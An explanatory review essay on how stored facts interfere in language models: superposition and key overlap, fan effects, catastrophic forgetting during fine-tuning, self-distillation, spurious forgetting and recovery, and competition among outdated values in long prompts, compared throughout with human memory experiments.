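A network that has room for a set of facts may still fail to learn them. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (Vural, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) analysed a one-layer transformer that has to find one informative word among distracting ones and give the answer that goes with it. When the texts were short, training reached nearly the best possible capacity with nearly the least possible data. Longer texts required either more dimensions or more examples, so packing facts into fewer dimensions makes them harder to learn. The proof covers only three steps of training, but experiments with longer training showed a similar pattern.

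None of these figures translates directly into the number of facts a large language model can hold, because real models have many layers and their keys are not random.

### Similar subjects and unequal strengths

Related subjects probably have similar keys, and training repeats some facts far more often than others. Both matter for the score of an answer y when the key of the question is x:

score(y) = Σ cₖ(vₖ·x)(uₖ·y)

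Here cₖ is the strength of each stored fact. If every encounter with a fact added another copy of its matrix, strength would be proportional to frequency. Ordinary training makes smaller changes once the network predicts an answer well, so strengths should differ less than frequencies do.

An obscure chemist's birthplace might be stored with strength 0.2 and a famous chemist's with strength 1. Their keys overlap by 0.3, and the vectors for their birthplaces are at right angles. For a question about the obscure chemist, the right answer scores 0.2 and the famous chemist's birthplace scores 1 × 0.3 = 0.3, so the store gives the wrong answer. It answers correctly about the famous chemist, because the right answer scores 1 and the wrong one scores only 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. In general, a weak fact loses to a strong one when the weak fact's strength divided by the strong fact's is smaller than the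 overlap between their keys.

Unlike errors caused by overload, these can occur in a store with only two facts. They also fall almost entirely on the weaker fact. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) applies a similar idea to rarely mentioned topics. In its model, recall succeeds when a fact's signal rises above a floor of interference, though the paper presents the model as inspired by superposition rather than derived from it. According to *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), key overlap also determines which old facts degrade when training adds new ones.

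A model that makes this mistake might make it every time. Language models turn scores into probabilities by taking exponentials, so the probabilities depend on how much the network magnifies the scores first. If it multiplies them by 20, the gap of 0.1 becomes 2, and the wrong birthplace gets 88% of the probability shared between the two. If it multiplies them by 100, the wrong birthplace gets more than 99.9%. Farquhar and colleagues' measure would miss an error this consistent.

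### What happens when facts share a subject or an answer?

The fan effect has two possible counterparts in this kind of store. The first occurs when a question has several stored answers, as when someone asks for a city in France. If n answers are equally strong, they all score 1 and each gets a probability of 1/n. If one answer appears more often in the training data, a network that has learned to predict the data gives it a probability equal to its share of the examples. ACT-R uses that share to calculate how strongly a cue activates a fact.

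The second case, different facts about one subject, is closer to Anderson's hippie in the park. Curie's birthplace and her profession have different keys because they answer different questions. In one of Nichani and colleagues' designs, the key is the sum of a vector for the subject and a vector for the relation, such as "born in". If these vectors are at right angles, the keys for two facts about the same subject have an overlap of ½.

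Asking where Curie was born then gives Warsaw a score of 1 and "physicist" a score of 0.5. Adding her husband and her prizes gives those answers 0.5 each too, but doesn't raise the score of "physicist". The extra facts only add noise to the other answers, about 0.16 for a hundred facts in 1,000 dimensions. A sum of pairs therefore predicts a strong fan effect for rival answers to one question, but only a weak one for different facts about one subject.

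Facts that share a relation cause more trouble, because they can share an answer too. Other people's birthplaces also overlap with the question about Curie by 0.5. If the store holds three people born in London, each adds 0.5 to London's score, and the total of 1.5 is higher than Warsaw's. Crosstalk tends to cancel when the answers are unrelated, but here it adds up because all three facts have the same answer. This is why Nichani and colleagues' result for plain sums requires every fact to have its own answer. They warn that capacity may otherwise fall as low as d.

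The same addition could produce the critical lure of a DRM list. Suppose a store links each of 15 list words to the answer "on the list". Each list word's key overlaps by 0.2 with every other list word's key and by 0.3 with the lure's. A list word then scores 1 + 14 × 0.2 = 3.8, while the lure, which was never stored, scores 15 × 0.3 = 4.5. An unrelated word scores about zero. If the lure's overlap were 0.25, it would score 3.75, almost the same as a list word. Hinton and colleagues' network produced the answer that gorillas like onions in much the same way.

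Nichani and colleagues also describe a design that uses only attention, which avoids the London problem by looking up the subject and the relation separately. "Curie" brings up every answer stored about her, and "born in" brings up every stored birthplace. Only Warsaw is on both lists, so it scores 2 while everything else on them scores 1. This resembles Anderson's idea that activation spreads from both the person and the location, except that here a subject with many facts doesn't divide a fixed supply of activation among them.

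The design still needs more dimensions as the fan grows, whether that fan is the number of facts about each subject or the number of different answers to each relation. This is the closest thing to a proved fan effect for a transformer. It covers only questions with a single right answer, so it leaves out questions with several, such as naming a city in France.

Some errors that look like interference have another cause. Nichani and colleagues followed a simplified transformer through training and found a stage at which it had learned which answers suit a relation but not which answer belongs to which subject. Asked for the capital of France, it would name the capital of a random country. They call this hallucination, and they proved that it happens even in a network whose vectors are all at right angles, where there is no crosstalk. A plausible wrong answer alone therefore doesn't show that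 stored facts have interfered with one another.

### What a nonlinear layer changes

So far, W has passed on all the crosstalk it produces. The feed-forward layers of a language model can remove some of it with their nonlinear filter, σ. Nichani and colleagues showed that a wide enough feed-forward layer can raise each key overlap to a power k, so that the readout becomes approximately

Σ uₖ′(vₖ′·x)ᵏ

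with the sum running over all the stored facts k′. A perfect match remains 1 at any power, but partial matches shrink. With k = 2, an overlap of 0.3 becomes 0.09. The famous chemist's birthplace then scores 0.09 instead of 0.3, and the obscure chemist's own birthplace wins with 0.2. With k = 3, typical crosstalk among 100,000 random facts in 1,000 dimensions would fall from 0.32 to about 0.001. That requires a much wider layer, so the network pays for the improvement with extra weights.

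Higher powers help less when many facts share an answer. Cubing the overlap of ½ gives 0.125, so London would outscore Warsaw only with more than eight people born in London, instead of more than two. But a real training set mentions thousands of people born in London. A trained network could still answer correctly because training, unlike simply adding up the facts, can directly lower London's score for Curie when the network gets the answer wrong.

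A nonlinear layer can also subtract a fixed amount and set any negative result to zero. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. A feature is a property of the input, such as whether a text is in French. When most features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

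Neighbouring directions in a pentagon overlap by 0.31, and non-neighbouring ones by −0.81. If only the first feature is present, with a strength of 1, the readings for the five features in order are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 from each reading and then setting negative numbers to zero leaves 0.69 for the first feature and zero for the rest.

But the filter can fail badly if two features are present together. If they are the first and third, each reads only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the second, which lies between them, reads 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. After the subtraction, the network's output includes the second feature, which was absent, but neither of the two that were present.

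The filter works well only because such collisions are rare. Shi and colleagues describe the simplest case, in which two features share one dimension. As the features become rarer, a nonlinear readout recovers both almost perfectly, whereas any linear readout misses at least half of the variation in each.

Filtering also weakens the signal, in this example from 1 to 0.69. A fact stored with a strength of 0.2 would disappear along with the noise. A network with a strict filter should therefore tend to have no stored answer for rare facts, while one with a loose filter should tend to give an answer that belongs to something else. Its output when it has no stored answer depends on other things, such as whether training rewarded guessing.

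### Why it helps to ask about one thing at a time

Even a store that is a plain sum of its facts is more accurate when asked one question at a time. In the store with 10,000 facts, looking up a single key produces typical crosstalk of 0.1. Adding ten keys together and looking them all up at once raises it to about 0.32, because the crosstalk from the ten lookups accumulates. The largest wrong score is then about 1.2, higher than the scores of most of the ten right answers. Storing ten times as many facts would increase crosstalk by the same amount.

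Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that real language models use the same neurons for things that never occur together. They looked for neurons that respond to 21 two-word phrases, including "social security" and "prime factors", in models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. The neurons they found for each phrase also responded to many unrelated ones, so no single neuron could identify a phrase.

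Adding the activations of three of these neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else. A different phrase may strongly activate one of the three but is unlikely to activate them all. This works because only one two-word phrase can end at any point in a text, so the model never has to represent two of them at once.

This is good evidence that language models use superposition for phrases, mostly in their early layers, but weaker evidence that they use it for facts. A person's name also picks out one subject at a time, so facts about people should suit superposition too. But the vector at that name also represents other things, such as the text's language and topic, and these may add crosstalk. Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons that seemed to respond only to French text or to one programming language, so models do not store everything in superposition.

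### Can stored memories blend?

In the examples so far, a wrong answer usually belonged to some other fact, but a store can also return something that lies between two memories. Suppose it links one person to both Norway and Denmark with equal strength. If the vectors for Norway and Denmark overlap by 0.2 with each other and each overlaps by 0.7 with Sweden's, Norway and Denmark each score 1.2 and Sweden scores 1.4. The store returns "Sweden", although it holds no fact connecting that person with Sweden.

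Blends can be more lasting in an energy-based model, a network that starts from a cue and changes its state step by step to lower a quantity called energy. Its memories are the low points where it stops. In the classical version, false low points appear when the network stores more patterns than it has room for. In *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy*, Hoover, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe a network that forms blends, which they call emergent memories, without being overloaded or losing any of the original patterns.

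In their network, each stored pattern attracts the state only within a radius r. At a distance D within that radius, the strength of its pull is 1 − (D/r)². The energy is lowest where the total pull from all the patterns is highest. Suppose the network stores two patterns on a line, at 0 and 1, and r is 0.8. At 0 the total is 1, because the other pattern is out of range. It falls to 0.94 at 0.2, then rises to 1.22 at the midpoint, where both patterns contribute. The network can therefore come to rest at either pattern or at 0.5, a blend of the two. The blend would not exist if r were below 0.5, and the originals would merge into it if r were above 1.

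Hoover and colleagues stored compressed versions of 40 photographs, and the network could recall all 40, along with many averages of two or more of them. Some of the averages looked like plausible new pictures, though many were blurry. They compare these averages, or emergent memories, to what happens when a language model states a false fact in one setting and the true one in another.

Hoover and colleagues did not test this comparison on a language model. It is appealing because it gives the error a cause, much as Hinton and colleagues' definition of confabulation did, but there are reasons to doubt it. A more common energy formula, closely related to attention, cannot form blends while keeping its stored patterns intact. A language model also must produce its next word from a fixed vocabulary, so a blend of two cities comes out as the name of some city and looks like any other wrong answer.

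### What overlapping storage predicts about human effects

The order of learning doesn't affect a plain sum, because adding A-B and then A-C gives the same matrix as adding A-C and then A-B. The cue A therefore retrieves B and C equally strongly, and each interferes with the other. A plain sum thus predicts equal proactive and retroactive interference at every delay. In people, however, retroactive interference is usually stronger at first, and proactive interference grows later.

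Two changes to the store could restore the difference. Each key could include the context in which its fact was learned, which drifts over time, as in most models of human memory. Or each new fact could change the matrix by an amount that depends on what the matrix already holds, as happens when a network is trained in stages.

The table gives the predictions of the plain sum, with no filter, context or error correction. These predictions apply to facts stored in the weights, not to text in the prompt.

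| Effect in people | Prediction for a plain sum of stored pairs |
|---|---|
| Proactive and retroactive interference | Both occur, with equal strength at every delay |
| More interference between similar material | Yes, in proportion to key overlap |
| Release from proactive interference when the category changes | Yes, because the new keys overlap less with the old ones |
| Recovery of the first list over time | No, because the matrix does not change with time |
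| Recognition holds up better than recall | Yes, because the right answer beats most rivals without beating all of them |
| Fan effect | Lower accuracy but no delay; strong for rival answers to one question, weak for different facts about one subject |
| Practice reduces the fan effect | Yes, if practice strengthens the fact more than its rivals |
| Retrieving one memory impairs related ones | No, because reading the matrix leaves it unchanged |
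| False recognition of the critical lure | Yes, if the keys of the list words overlap enough with that of the lure |
| Misinformation effect | Yes, if the false detail is at least as strong as the true one, whichever came first |

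## Does learning new facts make a language model misstate old ones?

The order of examples matters in ordinary training, unlike in a plain sum of stored facts, because each change to the weights corrects only the errors on the current examples, which may include none of the old facts. Companies train language models in stages, first on a large amount of general text and then on smaller, more specialised sets. A later stage causes retroactive interference in the weights if it makes the model misstate facts it used to get right.

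### Catastrophic forgetting

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network 17 sums that involved adding one, such as 4 + 1. Once it got them all right, they began teaching it 17 sums that involved adding two. After a single round of the new sums, it could no longer do the old ones.

McCloskey and Cohen then repeated Barnes and Underwood's A-B, A-C experiment with a network. At a point in the training when people could still recall about half of the first list, the network had lost almost all of it. It learned both lists easily when they were mixed together, so it had enough capacity for both.

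Roger Ratcliff found similar losses in 1990 in networks of several sizes and types. Robert French's review, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999), notes that these two papers generally get the credit for bringing the problem to researchers' attention. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1993) describes one remedy, training the network beforehand on many similar items. A language model has had roughly that kind of training before anyone teaches it something new, so it might forget less abruptly.

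### Two learning systems

McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, proposed that the brain learns in two places. The hippocampus, deep in the brain, stores a new experience first. It then helps to reinstate the experience in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, where connections change only a little each time. Old memories depend on these accumulated changes, which would explain why damage to the hippocampal system disrupts recent memories but spares older ones.

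McClelland and Goddard (1996), in *Considerations Arising From a Complementary Learning Systems Perspective on Hippocampus and Neocortex*, describe the hippocampus as replaying new episodes to the neocortex, interspersed with ongoing experience. This resembles mixing the two lists, which let McCloskey and Cohen's network learn both.

The hippocampus still has to store new memories quickly without mixing them up. O'Reilly and Norman point out in *Hippocampal and neocortical contributions to memory* that far fewer of its cells fire at once than in the neocortex, which reduces the overlap between memories. If each memory used a random 10% of the cells, two memories would share about 10% of their cells, compared with about 1% if each used 1%.

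The proposal is influential, but not everyone accepts it. Even if it is right, people don't escape interference altogether, since learning new word lists makes them forget old ones. A language model has no second set of weights for keeping new facts separate, so engineers who want replay have to add old examples to the new training data.

### Fine-tuning on unknown facts

Guy Kaplan and colleagues measured the damage in present-day models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They asked models each question, such as which country a place is in, 20 times with different worked examples in the prompt. A fact counted as known if the model always answered correctly and as unknown if it never did. They then fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5 on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested it on known facts that were not in the training set.

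Accuracy on those other facts reached 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points, to 78%, as it learned the unknown facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%, so the new facts caused the drop, not fine-tuning itself. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, lost 11 to 12 points.

Accuracy fell more on facts that a model had answered correctly only some of the time, by about 21 points for the small model and 18 to 19 for the larger ones.

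Forgetting also depended on how much the model learned. When Kaplan and colleagues updated only the small model's attention weights, it learned 1% of the unknown facts and still got 93% of the old ones right. When they updated only the feed-forward weights, it learned 94% of the unknown facts and forgot as much as in ordinary fine-tuning.

Lists of bare facts are an unusual kind of training data, so the researchers also fine-tuned the model on 15,000 examples of following instructions, where facts appear only in passing. On a test of 229 questions, accuracy on known facts rose at first, then fell 7.4 points from its peak, ending only 2.6 points below where it started.

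### Which new facts do the damage?

Kaplan and colleagues then invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some had names made from parts of real place names, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly.

Learning a million facts about places with name-like names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points, while learning the same number about random identifiers reduced it by no more than 4. Replacing the real countries with invented country names or random labels made little difference. Accuracy still fell by 38 to 41 points with name-like names and by about 4 with identifiers.

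They also made intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of a name-like place name with pieces of identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's vectors for each kind of name were to its vectors for real cities, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The table shows the losses after 10,000 new facts.

| Invented subject | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on known facts (points) |
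|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

This is the best evidence so far that key overlap governs forgetting in a language model, because the similarities existed before the training that caused the forgetting. But names that look more like real ones also share more of their spelling, so the experiment does not separate similarity of meaning from similarity of form.

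### Why overlap should matter

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with the summed-pairs store, in which the score of answer y for a subject with key k is u_y·(Wk). Training on a new fact raises the score of its answer, a, and lowers the score of every answer in proportion to the probability the model now gives it. To do that, it adds

η(u_a − ū)k_newᵀ

to W. Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and ū is the average of all the answer vectors, weighted by their current probabilities.

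An old subject reads the same matrix. Multiplying the addition by its key shows that the score of y for the old subject changes by

η × u_y·(u_a − ū) × (k_new·k_old)

The last factor is the key overlap. If keys have length 1, everything before it is the change in the new subject's own score, so the old subject's score changes by that amount times the overlap.

Suppose a model is learning that Bergadena is in Greece, and currently gives Greece a probability of 5% and Italy 60%. With a learning rate of 0.1 and answer vectors at right angles, one training step raises Bergadena's score for Greece by 0.095 and lowers its score for Italy by 0.06. If Milan's key overlaps with Bergadena's by 0.7, the same step raises Milan's score for Greece by 0.067 and lowers its score for Italy by 0.042. Italy's lead over Greece as the answer for Milan therefore shrinks by about 0.11. If the overlap were 0.1,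 the lead would shrink by less than 0.02.

Other new facts push towards other countries, so the pushes partly cancel. The net push typically grows with the square root of S, the sum of the squared overlaps between the old key and all the new ones. The model forgets the old fact when the net push exceeds the lead that the right answer had over its nearest rival. Forgetting should therefore increase with the number of new facts and their similarity to the old one, and decrease with the size of the lead. This fits the heavier losses among half-known facts. It also explains why forgetting levels off once the model has learned the new facts, since u_a − ū then shrinks towards zero.

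The rule predicts the order of the four rows in the table, which is all Kaplan and colleagues use it for. It is less accurate when the number of facts varies. If the similarities in the table are used as overlaps, S is about 200,000 (0.45² × 1,000,000) for a million identifiers and about 5,000 (0.71² × 10,000) for ten thousand name-like places. The identifiers should then do more harm, but they caused a loss of about 4 points, while the names caused a loss of 10.3. A likely reason is that vectors inside a language model are fairly similar whatever they represent, so a raw similarity of 0.45 may mean little real competition.

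### Is the model full, or just in the habit of answering?

The model stored a million new facts about subjects named by identifiers and forgot hardly any old ones. This suggests that when the model does forget old facts, the cause is not a lack of capacity, because a million new facts should then cause forgetting whatever their subjects are called.

Fine-tuning on facts about identifiers did far less damage than fine-tuning on facts about name-like places. This is evidence against another suggested explanation, that a model may learn to answer without any basis because every training example rewards an answer, even to questions the model could not have answered. Both kinds of facts should teach that habit equally well.

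Both arguments are convincing for the errors that Kaplan and colleagues counted, which were wrong answers to questions the model used to get right. But a habit of answering could still produce errors about things the model never knew.

Changes in the model's internal vectors also support the overlap explanation. Kaplan and colleagues measured how far the vectors for real places turned while the model trained on 10,000 new facts. By their measure, the vectors turned about 5% when the new subjects were identifiers and about 11% when the subjects were name-like. The vectors for real places also moved relative to one another.

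### Self-distillation

Kaplan and colleagues reduced the forgetting with self-distillation, which trains a model to stay close to an earlier version of itself. They first trained the model on known facts for one pass, so that it learned the question format, and saved a copy. They then continued with known and unknown facts together, while minimising

task error + λ × (difference from the copy's probabilities)

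where λ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the copy holds the model back. The difference covers all the possible next tokens, so the model has to raise the probability of Greece for Bergadena while disturbing the other probabilities as little as it can.

With self-distillation, accuracy on known facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned almost as many of the unknown facts. Penalties on changes to the weights helped much less, and the best of them left accuracy between 80% and 83%, compared with 91% for self-distillation. The rule suggests that this is because a weight penalty treats all changes of the same size alike, including those that would not affect Milan, whereas self-distillation limits how much the scores of competing answers change.

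A further test fits this explanation. Matching only the copy's 76 most probable tokens at each position reduced forgetting about as much as matching the whole vocabulary, but matching 76 random tokens did not reduce it.

### Do similar concepts interfere when a model learns them together?

Similar facts can also interfere with each other when both are new. In *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave real concepts made-up names, so that a model had to learn facts about them from scratch, such as that a certain creature can run. They trained GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, on each concept alongside the 100 most similar concepts, 100 moderately similar ones or the 100 least similar.

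Afterwards, the model gave the right answer an average probability of 57.5% when the companions were most similar, 67.2% when they were moderately similar and 75.9% when they were least similar. Similar concepts often share words in their answers, so Yao and colleagues ran a version in which the companions' answers shared no words with the target's. Similar companions still reduced the probability by 11.6 points, and shared words turned out to have helped slightly.

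The effect nearly vanished in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights under the original procedure, where the model scored 85.1% with the most similar companions and 86.7% with the least similar. It returned when each concept had only its 20 closest companions, repeated more often, but even then it mainly slowed learning. Since the model learned all these concepts at once, the experiment shows that similar items compete, not that later learning harms earlier learning.

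### Facts that disappear and come back

Spurious forgetting is a drop in a model's performance even though the knowledge survives. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found a case in which a model recovered old facts without further exposure to them.

Palit and colleagues trained a transformer on biographies of 4,000 invented people, each with a birthplace, an employer and four other attributes. They had randomly split the possible answers for each attribute into two halves, called red and blue here. Half of the people had only red answers and half had only blue. Once the model had learned all the facts, they trained it on 500 new people and no old ones.

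When the new people had a mix of red and blue answers, the model slowly forgot old facts of both colours. When they had only blue answers, it kept most of the old blue facts for a long time, but recall of the red ones fell sharply, partly recovered and then slowly declined. In a version of the transformer with feed-forward layers, recall of red facts fell from near 100% to 53% within 30 training steps, rose to 93% and later fell to 75%.

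Palit and colleagues explain this with a small associative memory in which every key has a part in common with all the others:

k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e

The vector μ is the same for every fact, e is different for each, and α sets how much the facts' keys share. The e vectors are nearly orthogonal, so any two keys overlap by about α.

*The collapse.* At first the model gives the new people a mixture of red and blue answers, so every error is corrected in the same direction, towards blue. Because every key contains μ, this correction also moves the internal vectors of all the old facts in one direction, at a speed of about α times the average error. This shift biases every old fact equally towards blue. The model then gives blue answers for the red facts, although their vectors keep their positions relative to one another.

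Before reading out an answer, the network rescales each vector to a fixed length, a step called normalisation. If a vector consists of an individual part of length 1 and a common shift of length 3 at right angles to it, rescaling the whole to length 1 shrinks the individual part to 0.32. Early in training this helps with the new people, because their individual parts still point to wrong answers. Once the model starts to learn which answer goes with each person, the shift weakens the effect of what it has learned, so training reduces the shift. If the shift falls from 3 to 1, the individual part rises to 0.71 for old facts as well as new ones, which helps the model recover the old ones.

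The size of the shift, s, grows or shrinks according to the sign of

σG − sI

where σ is the length of the individual part. G measures how much the shared direction favours the right answers over the model's current predictions, and I measures the same for the individual parts. At first G is positive and I is negative, so s grows. G drops to about zero once all the predictions are blue. When I turns positive, s starts to fall. Without normalisation, the second term disappears and the red facts never return.

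Individual parts of keys also overlap slightly by chance, so each old fact drifts a little towards the answers of the new facts with the most similar keys. This erosion differs from fact to fact, and nothing reverses it. When the small memory got a red fact wrong, it gave the closest new key's answer twice as often as a random new key's, which is the kind of crosstalk expected in such a store.

### Testing the explanation

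Palit and colleagues checked the mechanism in the transformer by subtracting the change shared by all old facts from each old fact's scores. In the version with feed-forward layers, this raised recall at the lowest point from 53% to 99%, but the slow erosion remained. In the version without those layers, the model recalled only 12% of red facts at the lowest point, but the right answer still ranked first among the red answers for 86% of red facts.

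The timing also fits. Changing the learning rate or the number of examples per step moved the lowest point between step 34 and step 100, but it always came when the model had learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts. With fewer new people, it came after the model had learned a larger share of the facts about them, as it did in the small memory.

They then tested OLMo 2, a language model with a billion weights and ordinary pretraining, on 422 real facts while teaching it about either invented people with random attributes or the makers of real but little-known products. No new answer began with the same token as an old one. To remove most of the shift, they subtracted the largest component from the total change in each weight matrix since the start.

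| New facts | Old facts recalled at step 80 | Old facts recalled at step 400 | Step 80, largest component removed | Step 400, largest component removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 28% | 38% | 77% | 70% |
| Real products | 73% | 55% | 88% | 79% |

The model had recalled 87% of the old facts before training. Removing a random component of the same size had no effect. Removing the largest component also reduced recall of the new facts, but the edited model still recalled more old facts than the unedited model had when it recalled the same number of new ones.

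Old facts about invented people partly came back by themselves, but those about real products did not. Palit and colleagues attribute this difference to clues in the product names. They argue that because a car's name hints at its maker, a direction shared by all the products stays useful, so training does not undo it. This explanation is plausible, but the two sets also differ in other ways, and the researchers tested only one pretrained model.

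These results also help explain why Kaplan and colleagues found old facts moving relative to one another and reported no recovery. In their main experiments, the new places were in the same countries as the old ones. That resembles the mixture of red and blue answers, where the corrections have little in common and only the slow, fact-by-fact damage builds up.

### Rehearsing some old facts

The distinction matters for replay, because rehearsing some facts might undo a shift that affects them all. In the small memory, Palit and colleagues included 16 of the 128 red facts in later training and tested the others. Replay raised recall of those others at its lowest point from 17% to 50%, but raised their final recall only from 54% to 62%. It therefore protected them much better from the collapse than from the erosion.

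Yao and colleagues had more success with GPT-2 Large, which they taught recent real-world facts and then trained on invented biographies. Afterwards, it recalled 1.9% of the facts with no replay and 60.9% when they replayed a random tenth of the concepts, so most of the facts it kept were ones they had not replayed. Recall rose to 69.2% when they used the model's internal circuits to choose concepts that seemed at risk of being forgotten.

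### Learning facts one at a time

People usually learn facts one at a time. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) imitated this in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* by teaching a 4-billion-weight version of Qwen3 twenty invented facts in sequence, such as that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained some models by repeating each fact in two fixed formats, and others on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences.

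After the twentieth fact, the models trained on repeated statements answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen correctly, while those trained on varied examples answered 46% correctly. With a second set of facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%.

O'Neill and colleagues then separately changed how they trained the model on the early fact and on ten later ones. Using varied examples of the later facts, instead of repeating one sentence, improved memory for the early fact by 37.6 points. Using varied examples of the early fact itself made no clear difference. But repeating one sentence also changes the weights more than 24 varied examples do, so the size of the change may matter more than the variety.

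A forgotten fact could still leave traces. In the 54 cases where a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact, a sentence stating that fact kept a median of 69% of the log-probability it had gained in training. For example, if training had raised the log-probability from −40 to −10, it would still be about −19. This suggests that the model partly retained the fact, but later training on similar invented statements could also have made the sentence more likely. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show that anyone could recover the answers.

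Some of the forgetting may reflect a general decline in the model's abilities rather than interference between facts. After twenty rounds of training on varied examples, its accuracy on a test of mathematics, general knowledge and following a format dropped from 81% to 62%.

### How similar is this to human forgetting?

Similarity increases interference in models, as it did for people learning adjectives in McGeoch and McDonald's experiment. But the standard human experiments, known as A-B, A-C, pair old cues with new responses, while Kaplan and colleagues gave the model new cues that only resembled the old ones. A closer test would teach a model that a city it knows is now in another country.

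Models also make intrusions. In the 54 cases of complete forgetting, O'Neill and colleagues found that 225 of the 327 wrong answers (69%) contained something from a fact the model had learned later. Intrusions accounted for much less of the forgetting in Melton and Irwin's experiment. But their participants could stay silent, whereas training had rewarded the model for always answering, so the difference may be only weak evidence about how either stores memories.

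In both people and models, much of what seems lost is still stored but hard to retrieve. The red facts at their lowest point resemble words that people can recognise but not recall, since the right answer usually still ranked above every other red answer. Yao and colleagues found a similar gap in GPT-2 Large. After learning the biographies, it recalled 1.9% of the earlier facts without replay, but chose the right answer from four options 40% of the time. Guessing alone would give 25%, so it could apparently still recognise about a fifth of them. But the slow erosion shows that models also lose facts in a way that better access does not repair.

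The common shift resembles a theory of human memory. Leo Postman and colleagues proposed in 1968 that people learning a second list suppress the responses from the first as a set, and that these responses return once the interference stops. In Palit and colleagues' transformer, the red answers also became unavailable as a set, while the links within the set survived.

Old memories return in both people and the model, but for different reasons. In people, spontaneous recovery comes with time, after they have stopped learning the second list. Time alone doesn't change a model, and its old facts came back because training on the new ones continued. If Palit and colleagues had stopped training when recall of the red facts was lowest, those facts would have stayed hidden.

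## What happens when many similar entries compete inside a prompt?

A prompt can contain both old and new facts without any change to the model's weights. For example, a patient's record might list forty blood pressure readings when the doctor wants only the latest. If the model gives an earlier reading instead, it shows proactive interference. It shows retroactive interference if the doctor asks for the first reading and gets a later one.

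### Competition for attention

For every token in a prompt, attention computes a key, which describes the token, and some content to pass on. When the model is about to answer, attention compares a query with every key and converts the results into weights that add up to 1. It then passes on the weighted average of every token's content.

Ordinary attention, which most language models use, keeps a separate key for every token, and later text cannot alter those keys because each token attends only to what came before it. *Attention as Conditioning* (Qiao, 2025) analyses linear attention, a variant that needs less computation and adds the whole prompt into one matrix. If the matrix stores n random entries in d dimensions, the average squared error in what it returns is (n − 1)/d. With 65 entries in 64 dimensions, the error is as large as the content.

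The entries therefore stay intact but compete when the model selects among them. *Learning to Forget* (2026) points out that every entry takes part in every attention computation and that the model cannot switch off an outdated one.

*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) analyses competition between entries in a one-layer transformer that copies each entry with a probability equal to its share of attention. Suppose the latest entry gets 20 times as much attention as each of k old ones. Its share is 20/(20 + k), which is 80% with 5 old entries, 50% with 20 and 20% with 80. Each of these fourfold increases in k lowers the share by 30 percentage points, so over this range the share falls almost linearly with the logarithm of k.

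The experiments below use arbitrary facts that exist only in the prompt, so they test this selection and not how the weights store facts.

### Keeping track of the latest value

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, extended the A-B, A-C design well beyond two associations per cue. They gave models a stream of updates, such as "visual art: Pollock" and "tools: plunger", to 46 categories, which they call keys. Each category received between 3 and 400 updates in shuffled order, and the model then had to give the latest value of every category. At 400 updates each, the prompt contained 18,400 pairs, all but 46 of them out of date.

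Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates. The models ranged from 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion weights. The largest still did fairly well at 400 updates, while all but one of the medium-sized models went from perfect accuracy to zero.

When a category had few updates, a model's wrong answers were usually values from just before the latest one. With more updates, the wrong answers came from further back. With the most updates, models increasingly gave words that did not appear among the category's updates, though many wrong answers still came from its first few values.

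Wang and Sun contrast this with work by Oberauer and Vockenberg (2009), in which people's accuracy fell at first and then levelled off as outdated items accumulated. The proposed explanation is that people detach the old value from its cue before they attach the new one. If so, the number of earlier values should soon stop affecting their accuracy, whereas a model still has all of those values in its prompt when it answers.

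*pi-llm*, the web page for Wang and Sun's dataset, reports human accuracy above 99% on the task. People could hardly keep 46 changing values in mind at once, so the figure presumably comes from people who tracked fewer categories or could look back at the text. It is a fair standard for a model that can also see the text, but it doesn't measure human memory.

### Interference or just a longer prompt?

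Adding updates also lengthens the prompt, which could cause errors by itself. Wang and Sun therefore fixed the prompt at 46 categories with 125 or 350 updates each, and varied how many categories they asked about. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when asked about two categories, but was right less than 5% of the time when asked about all 46.

Length alone cannot explain that drop. But each category kept the same number of old values, so the control changed how much the model had to report without changing how many old values competed with each answer.

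Guo and colleagues ran a more direct test. They asked about a single variable and varied how often the prompt reassigned it, using unrelated lines to keep the length constant. The 7-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5 was almost always right with no reassignments and got worse as old values accumulated. Larger models, including GPT-4o, handled more reassignments but still made errors with 64 old values. They answered every prompt of the same length (320 lines) correctly when it contained no reassignments, which is good evidence that the old values themselves cause the errors.

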